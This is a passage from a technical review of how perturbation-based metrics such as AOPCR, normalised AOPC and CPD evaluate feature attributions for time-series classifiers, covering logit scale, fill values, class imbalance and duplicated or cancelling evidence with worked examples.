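| AOPCR | 2.457 ± 0.655 | 12.060 ± 1.208 |
| NDCG@n | 0.681 ± 0.013 | 0.643 ± 0.019 |

AOPCR rose by a factor of 4.9 while NDCG@n fell slightly. The rankings may still have become somewhat more faithful to the model, because NDCG@n does not measure faithfulness. But nothing else in the results suggests that the explanations became five times as good.

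Rehman and Mondal attribute the increase to the training budget alone, but the recipes also differ in other ways. Their recipe stops training when the model no longer improves on held-out data, which took 184 epochs in one run. It also uses label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty. With their setting of 0.13 and ten classes, the usual form of label smoothing sets a target probability of 0.883 for the correct class and 0.013 for each of the others. The model reaches these targets when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.883/0.013), or about 4.2, and a larger gap would increase the training loss. MILLET's recipe sets a target of 1, which no finite gap can reach, so further training can keep reducing the loss by widening the gap. Label smoothing could therefore account for much of the difference, and the experiment does not separate its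 effect from that of the number of epochs.

AOPCR values based on logits are not comparable across recipes, and they are not very stable within one either. Over four runs with the same architecture, data and settings, the standard deviation was 0.655, more than a quarter of the mean.

### Averages over the UCR datasets

The scale problem also affects the main evidence that MILLET's explanations are better than those of ordinary networks. Early and colleagues evaluated both sets of explanations on 85 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection for time-series classification. These datasets have no labelled time points, so of the two metrics they could use only AOPCR. MILLET averaged 6.00, compared with 5.71 for the baseline of ordinary networks explained by class activation mapping.

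The figure of 6.00 is flattering because it averages the best score among four MILLET variants for each of three feature extractors. Conjunctive pooling, the variant the paper proposes, averaged 5.76, only 0.05 above the baseline. Those scores are for ensembles of five networks. For individual networks, conjunctive pooling had a larger lead, 5.78 against 5.42.

Each average also combines 85 models, one per dataset, whose logits have different scales. A dataset on which the model produces large logits gets more weight, whether or not the model's explanations are better there. Rehman and Mondal list the published scores for one MILLET model, conjunctive pooling with InceptionTime. These scores average 4.55 but range from −3.63 on the OliveOil dataset to 26.96 on Wine. Wine has only 54 test series, yet it alone raises the average by 0.27. This is nearly the whole gap between 6.00 and 5.71, although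 those figures also average over the other two feature extractors.

When Rehman and Mondal retrained this model with their own recipe, its average score fell from 4.55 to 0.81. The score on Wine dropped from 26.96 to 0.03, while OliveOil went from the lowest score to the highest, 3.79, so no single correction factor could convert one set of scores into the other. Their different stopping point and fill value may explain part of the change.

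Counting the datasets on which each method wins would stop Wine from dominating. This works well for comparing two attributions of the same model, such as SHAP and MILLET's own scores, but less well for comparing MILLET with the baseline, because they are separately trained networks whose logits may differ in scale even on the same dataset.

The same objection also applies to the trade-off that Early and colleagues report, in which more complex feature extractors predict better but are less interpretable. Their evidence is that AOPCR is highest for FCN, the simplest of the three networks, and lowest for InceptionTime, the most complex. But the scores would follow the same pattern if InceptionTime produced smaller logits, or if its logits fell less when half the series was removed, even if the explanations were equally good.

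### Making scores comparable

Several adjustments reduce the dependence on scale. The table shows their effect on the original ten-point model and the version with the tripled logit, using five removals and zero as the fill value. For the probabilities, the model has one other class, whose logit is always 0.

| Score | A, original | B, original | A, tripled | B, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPCR, logits | 2.4 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
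| AOPCR, probabilities | 0.320 | 0.127 | 0.355 | 0.155 |
| AOPCR ÷ starting logit | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| AOPC ÷ random AOPC | 3.0 | 1.67 | 3.0 | 1.67 |

Using probabilities removes most of the problem here. Tripling the logit raises B's score by about a fifth instead of tripling it, and no model's output can fall by more than 1. But when the model is highly confident, the first removals again have little effect on the probability. In the tripled version, removing point 4 halves the logit but lowers the probability only from 0.99999 to 0.998. An evaluator who stopped there would find almost no difference between A and B, so probabilities are poorly suited to very short curves such as SEA-Net's.

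Dividing by the starting logit exactly cancels any change in the scale of the logits. Rehman and Mondal do this in the figure that compares their model with MILLET, because the two models produce logits of very different sizes. However, the division does not cancel a constant added to every logit. Adding 10 to the logits of all classes leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it raises the ten-point model's starting logit to 14 and lowers A's score from 0.6 to 0.17. The division also fails if the starting logit is close to zero or negative.

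*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* reports each method's AOPC as a multiple of the random baseline. Changing the scale or adding a constant to the logits does not affect this ratio. The ratio becomes unstable when random removal has little effect, because the denominator is then small and noisy. With the 0.002 baseline from the clinical models, an error of 0.001 in the baseline would change the ratio by a third or more.

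Rehman and Mondal's remedy is to train every model with the same recipe and never compare the resulting AOPCR with published values. This removes the largest known source of error, but it requires retraining every baseline and does not guarantee equal logit scales. Different architectures can produce logits of different sizes, and early stopping lets the length of training vary. In one round of 15 models trained with these common settings, training lasted from 73 to 379 epochs.

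### Normalised AOPC

Even if all outputs had the same scale, models would differ in how high an AOPC they allow. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two linear models of four inputs, all equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1, and the correct attribution for each is its list of weights. Removing the inputs of f₁ in the correct order gives drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so the AOPC is 0.75. For f₂, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, and the AOPC is 0.90. Both attributions are perfect, but f₂ scores higher because it relies mostly on one input. A time-series model that recognises a class from a short spike would have the same advantage over one that uses a long, gradual trend.

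Their solution is to find the highest and lowest AOPC that any ordering could achieve for a given model and input, and to place the actual score between them:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The limits are 0.5 and 0.75 for f₁ and 0.35 and 0.90 for f₂, so both correct attributions get 1. In the ten-point example with five removals, the limits are 0 and 3.6, and ordering A gets 1 while ordering B gets 0.56. Tripling the logit changes neither score.

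After normalisation, a score of zero marks the worst possible ordering rather than chance performance. A random ordering of the ten-point series scores 0.33 on average. To keep chance at zero, an evaluator could instead divide the AOPCR by the highest AOPCR that any ordering achieves, which gives 1 for A and 0.33 for B.

Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods on five text datasets. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest achievable AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model but poor for the second. They also found eleven published studies that had compared raw AOPC between models.

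Edin and colleagues found that normalising AOPC often changed the ranking of models but rarely that of attribution methods. They compared rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's correlation, where 1 means the same order. For MoRF removal, the correlation for model rankings was between 0.71 and 0.93 on four datasets and only 0.25 on the fifth. For rankings of attribution methods, it was at least 0.81 on all five. The high correlation for attribution methods is expected, because normalisation cannot reorder the attributions for a single input and model. It can change their order only when scores are averaged over inputs, by changing how much each input counts. They therefore consider raw AOPC good enough for ranking attribution methods on one model and dataset, but note that they tested too few cases to rule out exceptions.

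The main obstacle for time series is finding the limits, because an exhaustive search has to try every ordering, 3.6 million for ten points. Edin and colleagues therefore use beam search, which builds orderings one input at a time, tries every remaining input as the next one, and keeps only the best few partial orderings at each step. Finding both limits takes about B × N² runs of the model, where N is the number of inputs and B is the number of orderings kept. Keeping five orderings was enough on four of their datasets, but the fifth dataset needed 1,000. If the search misses the best ordering, the upper limit is too low, and a good attribution can score above 1.

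With B = 5, a WebTraffic series of 1,008 points would need about five million runs. Without batching, these would take 11 hours at 8 milliseconds each. The limits do not depend on the attribution, so the evaluator can reuse them for every method tested on the same model.

Searching over 20 fixed segments of the series instead of single points would reduce the search to at most 2,000 runs. However, each block in MILLET's procedure consists of whichever points the attribution ranks next, wherever they lie in the series. An attribution that picks out scattered points could therefore beat the best ordering of segments, so the limits from the segment search would be valid only for attributions that also score whole segments.

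## What to put in place of a removed time point

All the scores so far for the ten-point series depend on overwriting removed points with zeros. The model treats any replacement value as a measurement. In a record of an appliance's electricity use, for example, a zero means the appliance was off.

Another common fill value is the mean of the series, 0.8 in the example. Overwriting point 4 with the mean lowers the logit by 1.2 instead of 2. Overwriting point 3 also lowers the logit, by 0.8, because the formula subtracts x3. Filling with zeros does not show this effect, because points 3 and 8 are already zero. The table gives the AOPCR of four orderings after five removals.

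| Fill value | Drop from point 4 or 7 | Drop from point 3 or 8 | A (4, 7, 1, 2, 3) | B (5, 6, 4, 7, 1) | 4, 7, 3, 8, 1 | 3, 8, 4, 7, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Series mean (0.8) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 0 | 1.76 | 1.44 |
| Series maximum (2) | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

With the mean as the fill value, ordering B does no better than chance. Ordering A is no longer the best, because it puts points 1 and 2, which have no effect, ahead of points 3 and 8. With the maximum, A does worse than chance, and the best orderings start with points 3 and 8.

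The correct ordering depends on the fill value, just as integrated gradients depends on its reference series. Scores computed with a zero reference give an optimal ordering when the evaluator fills with zeros, and the same holds for the mean. The choice of fill value therefore also favours certain attribution methods.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this for linear models. If the fill value is zero, the attributions with the best deletion score include integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. If the evaluator instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed value, plain gradients are optimal, because the average effect then depends only on a point's weight and not on its value. (This noise is never negative, so the removals have to start with the most negative gradients. Adding it to point 4 would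 raise the logit.)

Zero and the mean are often the same number. The UCR series usually come standardised, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so replacing a point with zero in those series is equivalent to the second row of the table.

### What each fill does to the series

A constant creates a step wherever it meets the original values. The ten-point model ignores most such steps because it reads only four fixed positions, but a convolutional network may respond to a step anywhere. A second model, whose logit is the total size of all changes between neighbouring points, also gives the original series a logit of 4. Overwriting point 5 with zero raises this logit to 8, and overwriting it with 0.8 raises it to 6.4, because either replacement interrupts the plateau and adds a step on each side of the point.

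The local mean replaces a point with the average of a window around it. This makes the steps smaller but leaves some of the evidence in place. If each edge point of the ten-point series becomes the average of itself and its two neighbours, the original model's logit falls only to 1.33, a third of its starting value. A wider window removes more of the evidence, but its average approaches a constant. Baer and colleagues used windows of 10% of the series, or 50 points on the FordA dataset of sensor recordings. On that dataset, one attribution method had a degradation score of 0.127 with the local mean and 0.130 with zeros.

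Random noise avoids flat stretches, but it makes a smooth series jagged and the score partly random. Suppose the evaluator draws replacement values from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the ten-point series (0.8 and 0.98). The average effect is the same as that of substituting the mean, but about one draw in nine exceeds 2, and overwriting point 4 with such a value raises the logit. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the test with several draws.

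Replacement values taken from another series are at least ones the sensor can produce, although the data may still jump where the two series meet. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* describes a time-series metric that takes them from a series of the opposite class. The output may then fall because the new values support the other class, even if the old ones did not support the original class.

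Interpolation draws a straight line between the nearest remaining points, so it creates no abrupt steps. However, it can restore the value the evaluator meant to remove. If only point 5 is missing, the line gives it the value 2 again. The effect of a removal also depends on which neighbours remain. When points 4 and 7 are removed first, points 5 and 6 keep the interpolated values high, and the logit falls only to 2. When the whole plateau is removed, the line is flat and the logit is 0. If missing values at the ends are copied from the nearest remaining point, the AOPC is 2.0 for A and 1.9 for B, so the better ordering, A, loses almost all of the large advantage it had with zeros (3.6 against 2.0).

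More sophisticated reconstruction methods have the same weakness. Picard and colleagues discuss an image model that recognises huskies by the snow in the background. If a generative model fills in the removed snow, it will probably generate more snow and so restore the evidence.

A neutral fill is hard to find. In WebTraffic, for example, several common choices resemble one of the dataset's classes. On the original scale of the data, a long run of zeros would look like the near-zero stretch that defines the Cutoff class. A local mean would imitate the Average class, which Early and colleagues created by smoothing a stretch with a moving average, and random values would imitate the Noise class, which they created by adding random noise. An isolated value that differs sharply from its neighbours resembles the Spikes class. Interpolation could restore much of the linear trend that defines the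 Wander class. If the model has predicted Cutoff and the evaluator overwrites the correct points with zeros, the pattern remains, so a faithful attribution scores poorly.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Even a fill that resembles no class can produce a series unlike anything in the training data. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this a critical flaw of attribution methods that mask parts of the input, because the model's outputs for such series are unreliable. Evaluation by removal has the same problem. Picard and colleagues cite Hooker and co-workers' argument that when performance falls, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether the cause is lost information or an input unlike the training data.

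An input can be unfamiliar to a model even when each value in it is ordinary. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) evaluates a classifier that receives a set of concept weights for each segment of a series. The weights for a segment sum to 1, so replacing them all with zeros creates an input that cannot normally occur. The paper also defines tests that replace them with equal weights or with the average weights from the training set, both of which keep the sum at 1.

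Picard and colleagues measured the problem on images, using 11 fills and more than 20,000 explanations. They measured how much information a fill removed by the drop in the model's logits, and how unfamiliar the filled image was by its distance from the nearest training example in the network's internal representation. Fills that removed more information also produced less familiar images. Most fills did not produce a neutral input even when they covered the entire image, since the model still predicted a class confidently.

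These results also affect the choice between deletion and insertion. The ranking of attribution methods changed greatly with the fill under deletion but was fairly stable under insertion. However, about 80% of the insertion score came from images unfamiliar to the model, since insertion starts with only fill values. The stable ranking may therefore reflect which attributions make the image familiar again fastest. Most of the deletion score came from steps where the image was still fairly familiar.

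One proposal is to generate a fill image for each model by optimisation, so that the input to the model's final layer is close to zero. This improved the trade-off, but the fill is specific to the model and was tested only on images. A simpler precaution for time series is to run the model on a series made entirely of fill values. If the model confidently predicts a class, the fill is not neutral.

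### Deleting points instead of overwriting them

Some models accept series of different lengths, so an evaluator can delete points without replacing them. MILLET's formula for AOPCR does this. Early and colleagues add that the remaining points keep their original positional encodings, which are numbers that mark each point's place in the series. Point 21, for example, is still encoded as point 21 after the first 20 points are deleted.

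Their description does not make clear whether they delete the points from the raw series or only after feature extraction, because they use the word "bag" for both the series and the vectors computed from it. The raw series seems more likely. The network adds positional encodings after feature extraction, and keeping the original encodings takes special care only if the deletion happens before they are added. But the evaluator could also delete the vectors just before adding the encodings, and the two procedures test different things.

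Deleting a time point from the raw series avoids artificial values but joins up points that were not neighbours, so an edge can survive the removal of the points that formed it. If points 4 and 7 of the ten-point series are deleted, the rest is 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, which still has a step up and a step down. For the model that adds up all changes between neighbours, the logit stays at 4. Ordering A gets an AOPC of only 0.4 on that model, while ordering B gets 1.6 because it removes the whole plateau by the fourth step.

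Deletion after feature extraction creates no new edges, but each vector already contains information about neighbouring points, so traces of a deleted point remain in the others. More seriously, in two of MILLET's four versions, conjunctive pooling and a simpler one without attention weights, the logit is the average of the scores that serve as the attribution. If the evaluator deletes points at this stage, the new logit is the average of the remaining scores. Deleting the highest scores first gives the lowest possible average at every step, so the attribution's ordering always gets the highest AOPC that any ordering can achieve on that model. The same holds for class activation mapping on an ordinary network. In these cases the AOPC follows from the arithmetic of the last layer and cannot show whether the scores correctly describe the influence of the raw time points. Anyone who uses this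 metric with MILLET should therefore state where the deletion takes place.

### Sixteen fills on three datasets

Schlegel and Keim compared 16 ways of overwriting points, using three UCR datasets and seven attribution methods. Nine overwrote single points and seven overwrote segments of 10% of the series. The fills included zeros, means, the dataset's maximum and minimum, random values, and values above or below the range of the data. They counted how many of the training series changed class.

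| | FordA | FordB | ElectricDevices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of series | 3,601 | 3,636 | 8,926 |
| Highest share that changed class | 58% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Attribution method | Saliency (gradient-based) | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP |
| Fill | Below the data's range, in segments | Zeros, in segments | Dataset maximum, single points |
| Lowest share that changed class | 40% | 13% | 42% |

The share was lowest on each dataset when occlusion, an attribution method that itself overwrites parts of the input, was combined with segments of values above the data's range. Baer and colleagues cite this study as showing that the share is at most 60% on most datasets, but this is true only for FordA.

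The best attribution method depended on the fill. On FordA, occlusion was the best of the seven methods when single points were set to zero, with 2,029 series changing class. It was the worst when segments were set to values below the data's range, with 1,639. Schlegel and Keim conclude that one fill is not enough to compare attribution methods. They also warn that values outside the data's range act like an adversarial attack. On FordA, such values changed the class only after many points had been overwritten, but a late change counts as much as an early one in these totals.

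Only 14 of the 16 fills were distinct in practice. Zeros and what the study calls the local mean gave identical counts for every method and dataset, both for single points and for segments, as expected if that mean is taken over a whole standardised series, which has a mean of zero.

Another pattern suggests that some of the counts are weak evidence about the attributions. On FordA, between 1,743 and 1,746 series changed class under every combination of the nine single-point fills and the six methods other than occlusion. The smaller class makes up 48.7% of the training set, or about 1,754 series. Most likely, nearly every series from one class changed to the other and hardly any changed in the opposite direction, regardless of the fill or the ranking. The FordB counts follow much the same pattern. Schlegel and Keim suspect that their FordB model learned a narrow range of values for one class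 and assigns everything else to the other. If so, overwriting enough points would move any series into the second class.

### Differences between classes

To investigate such differences directly, Baer and colleagues trained two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on four UCR datasets (FordA, FordB, ElectricDevices and Wafer). They took 300 test series per class and explained each prediction with five attribution methods. They overwrote 2% of the points at a time, up to 50%, and calculated the degradation score, which is the average gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves. Their fills included zeros, local means, random noise, values with the sign flipped and nine constants from −2 to 2.

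Replacing removed time points with zeros or local means often gave the highest average scores, but these averages hid large differences between classes. On FordB, with InceptionTime and local means, the better attribution methods scored well on one class and close to zero on the other.

To account for this, they propose a class-adjusted degradation score:

DS_c = mean DS − α × Δ.

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, from 0 to 1, and Δ measures how much the classes differ. For two classes, Δ is half the absolute difference between their mean scores. For C classes, it is

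Δ = (sum of |DSᵢ − DSⱼ| over all pairs of classes) / (C × (C − 1)),

where DSᵢ is the mean score for class i. If one of two equally large classes scores 1 and the other 0, the mean is 0.5, the penalty at full strength is 0.5, and the adjusted score is 0. In fact, with two equally large classes and α = 1, the adjusted score is always the mean score of the worse class. This makes it possible to recover approximate class means from the published results. The table does so for occlusion on InceptionTime.

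| Dataset and fill | Mean score | Adjusted score | Implied class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, zeros | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.41 and 0.00 |
| FordB, zeros | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.19 and 0.02 |
| Wafer, zeros | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.54 and 0.02 |
| Wafer, normal noise | −0.204 | −0.419 | 0.01 and −0.42 |

On all three datasets, the good average from replacing removed time points with zeros comes almost entirely from one class. On Wafer, occlusion ranks best of the five attribution methods when the replacement is zeros and worst when it is normal noise, although the model and the attributions are the same.

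These differences matter more when the classes are unequal in size. One class makes up 89% of Wafer's test set. Without equal sampling of the classes, the average score with zeros as the replacement would be about 0.48 if the larger class were the one that scores well, and about 0.07 if the smaller class were.

Baer and colleagues suggest that a classifier may learn to associate a fill value with one class. Overwriting points in a series of that class with that value then supports the prediction, however good the ranking is. Their results with constant fills fit this explanation. On FordA and FordB, a fill of 0.5 often gave the best adjusted scores, while negative constants mostly gave negative scores. But they infer the association from these patterns and do not test it separately. Their follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025),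 uses synthetic series in which the positions of the class features are known.

Another possible explanation is that FordA and FordB are anomaly-detection tasks, and a model may recognise the normal class by the absence of an anomaly. A normal series then contains no points whose removal would lower the output, so every ordering scores close to zero. An attribution method would receive a poor adjusted score even though no method could do better. An evaluator can check this by searching for the best achievable ordering in each class, as normalised AOPC does.

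The adjustment also weakens as the number of classes grows. Suppose six of the seven classes in ElectricDevices score 1 and the seventh scores 0. The mean is 0.86 and the penalty only 0.14, so the adjusted score is still 0.71. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over pairs may understate the problem there. They recommend reporting results by class, which reveals the failure however many classes there are.

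### Training on altered series

One remedy is to add altered series to the training data, so that the model learns to handle the replacement values. Baer and colleagues credit Turbé and co-workers with doing this in InterpretTime, an evaluation framework for time series that draws its replacement values from a normal distribution by default. After such training, a fall in the model's output is more likely to result from the loss of evidence.

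The method requires control over training, and the resulting model may rely on different time points from the model that the evaluator wanted to explain. It is therefore more suitable for a developer who is still building a model than for an auditor who has received a finished one. It also cannot make every fill neutral. For example, a model for WebTraffic has to treat noise as evidence for the Noise class, so it cannot also learn to ignore noise everywhere.

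Even with familiar replacements, an average can hide differences between series. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) notes that InterpretTime's two metrics give only the average performance over a dataset. It proposes plotting the distribution of score drops across series, which could reveal a group of series whose scores hardly drop.

### Retraining after removal

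An evaluator can also remove the top-ranked points from every series, train a new model on the altered data and measure its accuracy. The fill values are then no longer outside the model's training distribution. Sarpong and Commey include retraining alongside perturbation in their general scheme for evaluating attributions.

But retraining tests whether the remaining points still contain information about the class, not whether the original model used the removed ones. Suppose a dataset consists of completely flat series and series with a plateau like the one in the example. Ordering A correctly removes points 4 and 7 first, but a new model can still recognise the plateau from points 5 and 6. Its accuracy stays high, so a faithful attribution scores poorly. The new model can also learn the class from the shape of the overwritten area.

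Retraining is also slow. Testing five attribution methods at ten removal levels requires training 50 new models. Early and colleagues needed about ten minutes to train one MILLET model on a dataset of 175 training series, so the full test would take more than eight hours even on a dataset that small.

### Averaging over several fills

Averaging results over several fills does not require retraining the model under test. According to Baer and colleagues, Serramazza and co-workers did this in an extension of InterpretTime and also overwrote the series in chunks. *Robust Evaluation of Attribution Methods for Explainable Time Series Classification* (Nguyen, 2025) presents AMEE, a framework that combines several ways of altering the series with several "referee" classifiers. AMEE's rankings agreed closely with the known class positions in synthetic data and with experts' explanations in selected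 real datasets.

That agreement is encouraging for finding the informative parts of a series. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness to a particular model, because the model may use only some of what labels and experts mark, and the referee classifiers may rely on different points.

An AOPCR averaged over several fills still depends on which fills are included. In the ten-point example, averaging over the three fills in the first table gives 0.91 for A and −0.13 for B. Because that model is linear, a single fill of 0.93, the average of 0, 0.8 and 2, gives the same scores. Leaving out the maximum raises A's score to 1.76 and B's to 0.4.

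Averaging over several fills helps little unless the fills have different biases. For occlusion on FordB with InceptionTime, Baer and colleagues found that one class had scores close to zero with all six of their main fills, so an evaluator would still learn almost nothing about that class from the average. They suggest choosing fills that push the model towards different classes. An evaluator could find such fills by running the model on series that each consist of a single candidate value, and then report the scores for each fill and class before averaging them.

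## Time points that duplicate or cancel one another

A perturbation curve would be hard to interpret even with a perfectly neutral fill value, because each step shows the effect of removing one point after certain others have been removed. In the ten-point model, the order does not change a point's effect. The logit is a weighted sum, so removing point 4 always lowers it by 2. In most trained networks, the effect of removing a time point depends on which others remain, so the measured effects change with the removal order.

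### Duplicated evidence

Suppose a model's logit is the larger of x4 and x7, and both values are 2 in the ten-point series. Overwriting either point alone with zero leaves the logit at 2, while overwriting both lowers it to 0. If the evaluator removes point 4 and then point 7, point 4 appears to have no effect and point 7 appears to account for the whole prediction. Removing them in the opposite order reverses this result. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to successive removal in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, using a model that responds if either of two inputs is active.

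Text has the same problem. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that a review praising a film with three synonyms stays positive when any one of them is deleted. They see this as a fault of metrics that remove a single word, and argue that AOPC overcomes it by also removing several. But AOPC does so only when the attribution credits all the copies. On the larger-of-two model, ordering A (4, 7, 1, 2, 3) produces drops of 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, so its AOPC over five removals is 1.6, the highest possible. An attribution that credits only point 4 might produce the ordering 4, 1, 2, 3, 5, which has an AOPC of 0.

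Insertion gives both orderings a perfect score because adding point 4 to a series of zeros immediately raises the logit to 2. Either copy is sufficient for the prediction, but neither is necessary.

Some models have no single correct ordering even for removal. Suppose the logit is the larger of x4 and x7, plus half of x5, and equals 3. Removing point 5 causes the largest drop of any single point, 1, and removing points 4 and 7 causes the largest drop of any pair, 2. No ordering can start with point 5 and also have points 4 and 7 as its first two. The order 5, 4, 7 gives cumulative drops of 1, 1 and 3, while 4, 7, 5 gives 0, 2 and 3, and the AOPC is 1.67 for both.

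An attribution can avoid depending on a single removal order by averaging over many, as SHAP does. In the larger-of-two model, point 4 then gets a score of 1, the average of no effect when it is removed before point 7 and an effect of 2 when it is removed after. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026) applies this averaging to models that locate actions in videos. For the class score, the averaged attributions were more faithful than integrated gradients on every metric, with both models and both datasets. But the deletion and insertion tests used to measure faithfulness still follow a single order for each attribution.

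Equal scores for duplicates can also push other evidence down the ranking. *Greedy PIG* (2023) proves that integrated gradients with a zero reference gives the same score to all inputs that affect the model only through their maximum, so copies of one strong input can fill all the top places. To avoid this, the paper selects one copy, adds it to the reference and recomputes the scores, after which the other copies score zero. This ordering suits insertion, where each new point should add something, but it would do badly in deletion, because the copies at the bottom of the ranking keep the output high.

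### Neighbouring values in a series

Many measurements change slowly, so neighbouring time points often carry nearly the same information. Masking one important value therefore does not remove what it tells the model, as Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, note. They tested this on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, with a model that predicts death from 28 measurements taken every hour for 48 hours. Each attribution score belongs to one measurement at one hour. They compared three ways of removing a value:

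- END overwrites the value and all later values of the same measurement.
- STD stops as soon as the measurement has moved more than one standard deviation away from the first overwritten value.
- STD-BAL works like STD but continues down the ranking until it has overwritten a fixed number of values.

END removes the most information, but it favours attributions that pick early hours. Picking a value at hour 5 overwrites 44 values, while picking one at hour 45 overwrites only 4. Integrated gradients tends to pick late hours, and its ranking relative to several other methods differed between END and the other two strategies. Overwriting a fixed number of values introduces a different bias, because it removes a smaller share of any information spread over many hours.

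Removing points in blocks helps with some duplicates. If points 4 and 7 fall in the same block, the larger-of-two logit drops by 2 in one step, and neither point looks useless. But MILLET's blocks group points by neighbouring rank, not neighbouring position, so a copy that the attribution ranks low stays in the series when the high-ranked copy is removed. An evaluator can remove a continuous segment around each top-ranked point. This removes nearby copies whatever their rank, but it doesn't show which point in the segment mattered. It also leaves in copies that are far apart, such as two similar heartbeats in one trace.

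### Effects that cancel

Time points can also push the output in opposite directions. Suppose the logit is x4 + x7 − 2·x5 and all three values are 2, so it starts at 0. With a zero reference, points 4 and 7 each score 2 and point 5 scores −4. Sorting by absolute value puts point 5 first.

| Point removed | none | 5 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Change from the previous step | – | +4 | −2 | −2 |

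Every removal changed the logit, and the absolute changes add up to 8, but the net change is zero. An evaluator who removes all three points in one block would conclude that none of them matters. The AOPC is negative (−2) because the logit stays above its starting value until the last step.

Sorting by signed score delays the cancellation. Points 4 and 7 are perturbed first, which lowers the logit to −4. But point 5, the most influential of the three, comes last, so a curve that stops early omits it.

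### TIMING's argument and metrics

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue in *TIMING* that cancellation has misdirected research on time-series attributions. Common tests remove all the top-ranked points at once and compare the prediction before and after. The effects add up when the points all push the prediction the same way, but partly cancel when a correct ranking mixes supporting and opposing points. The tests therefore favour methods whose top-ranked points all push the same way, even if the ranking is poor.

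Their clearest evidence comes from sorting the same attributions in two ways. On MIMIC-III, they removed the top 10% of points according to integrated gradients. The model kept 97.4% of its predictions when they sorted the points by absolute value, but only 85.5% when they sorted by signed value. With signed sorting, integrated gradients beat three more recent methods, for which the model kept between 93.0% and 99.1% of its predictions.

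This does not prove that the older test is wrong. A user who wants to know which points support the prediction needs the signed order, and Jang and colleagues themselves write that users typically want to find such points. The absolute order instead shows which points move the output in either direction.

For that second question, they propose the cumulative prediction difference (CPD):

CPD = ‖F(x₀) − F(x₁)‖ + ‖F(x₁) − F(x₂)‖ + … + ‖F(x_{K−1}) − F(x_K)‖.

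Here xₖ is the series after removing the k points with the highest absolute scores, and F(xₖ) is the model's list of class probabilities for that series. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. AOPC compares each step with the unaltered series, while CPD compares it with the previous step, so opposite changes cannot cancel. A higher CPD is better.

Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) uses the same formula but removes the points with the lowest absolute scores first. A lower value is better, since removing unimportant points should hardly change the prediction.

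Suppose the model in the table has one other class, whose logit is always 0. The probabilities of the first class are then 0.50, 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50. They change by 0.48, 0.10 and 0.38, and the other class's probability changes by the same amounts, so the CPD is 1.93.

### How the ranking of methods changed

The paper's attribution method, also called TIMING, is a version of integrated gradients that keeps random segments of the series at their real values while the rest rises from zero. Jang and colleagues compared it with 13 existing methods on two synthetic datasets and six real ones, which cover intensive care, physical activity, boiler faults, epileptic seizures, semiconductor wafers and the power use of freezers. The table gives some of the results for MIMIC-III, with zero as the fill value. Lower is better in the middle column.

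| Method | Predictions kept after removing 20% at once | CPD, 50 removals |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 0.013 |
| Extrmask | 93.2% | 0.204 |
| GradSHAP | 97.5% | 0.327 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

ContraLSP, which learns a mask over the series, fell from first place among the 14 methods to last. Extrmask, which also learns a mask, fell from second to fourth. The CPP results suggest a possible reason, since removing the points that these two methods rank lowest still changed the predictions considerably. Jang and colleagues say that such methods tend to give zero importance to points that count against the prediction. But cancellation may not explain the whole reversal, because the two columns also differ in how many points they remove and in whether a small change in probability counts.

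With zeros as the fill value, TIMING had the highest CPD on all six real datasets. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 1.0% on the freezer data to 109.8% on the boiler data. The same paper introduced both the metric and the winning method, so the result needs support from other tests.

Which attribution method performs better can depend on the test. Leung and colleagues' WinIT method scores a value by its effect on predictions over several later hours. In their END test on MIMIC-III, they removed 50 values per patient and measured the drop in the model's AUC, which measures how well it separates patients who died from survivors. AUC fell by 0.099 for WinIT and by 0.020 for integrated gradients, the smallest drop among the eight methods. In the CPD test, WinIT scored 0.020 and integrated gradients 0.342. Both groups explained single-layer recurrent networks trained on nearly the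 same data. Much of the difference probably arises because one test removes whole stretches of a measurement and the other removes single values.

Not all researchers have adopted the step-by-step approach. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) still measures the net shift between the original and the altered prediction. *TimeSliver* (2026) avoids cancellation by testing points with positive and negative scores separately. It masks the 2% or 5% of points with the most negative scores and checks whether the logit of the predicted class rises. This also verifies the direction of the effect, which CPD does not measure.

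### What the new metrics miss

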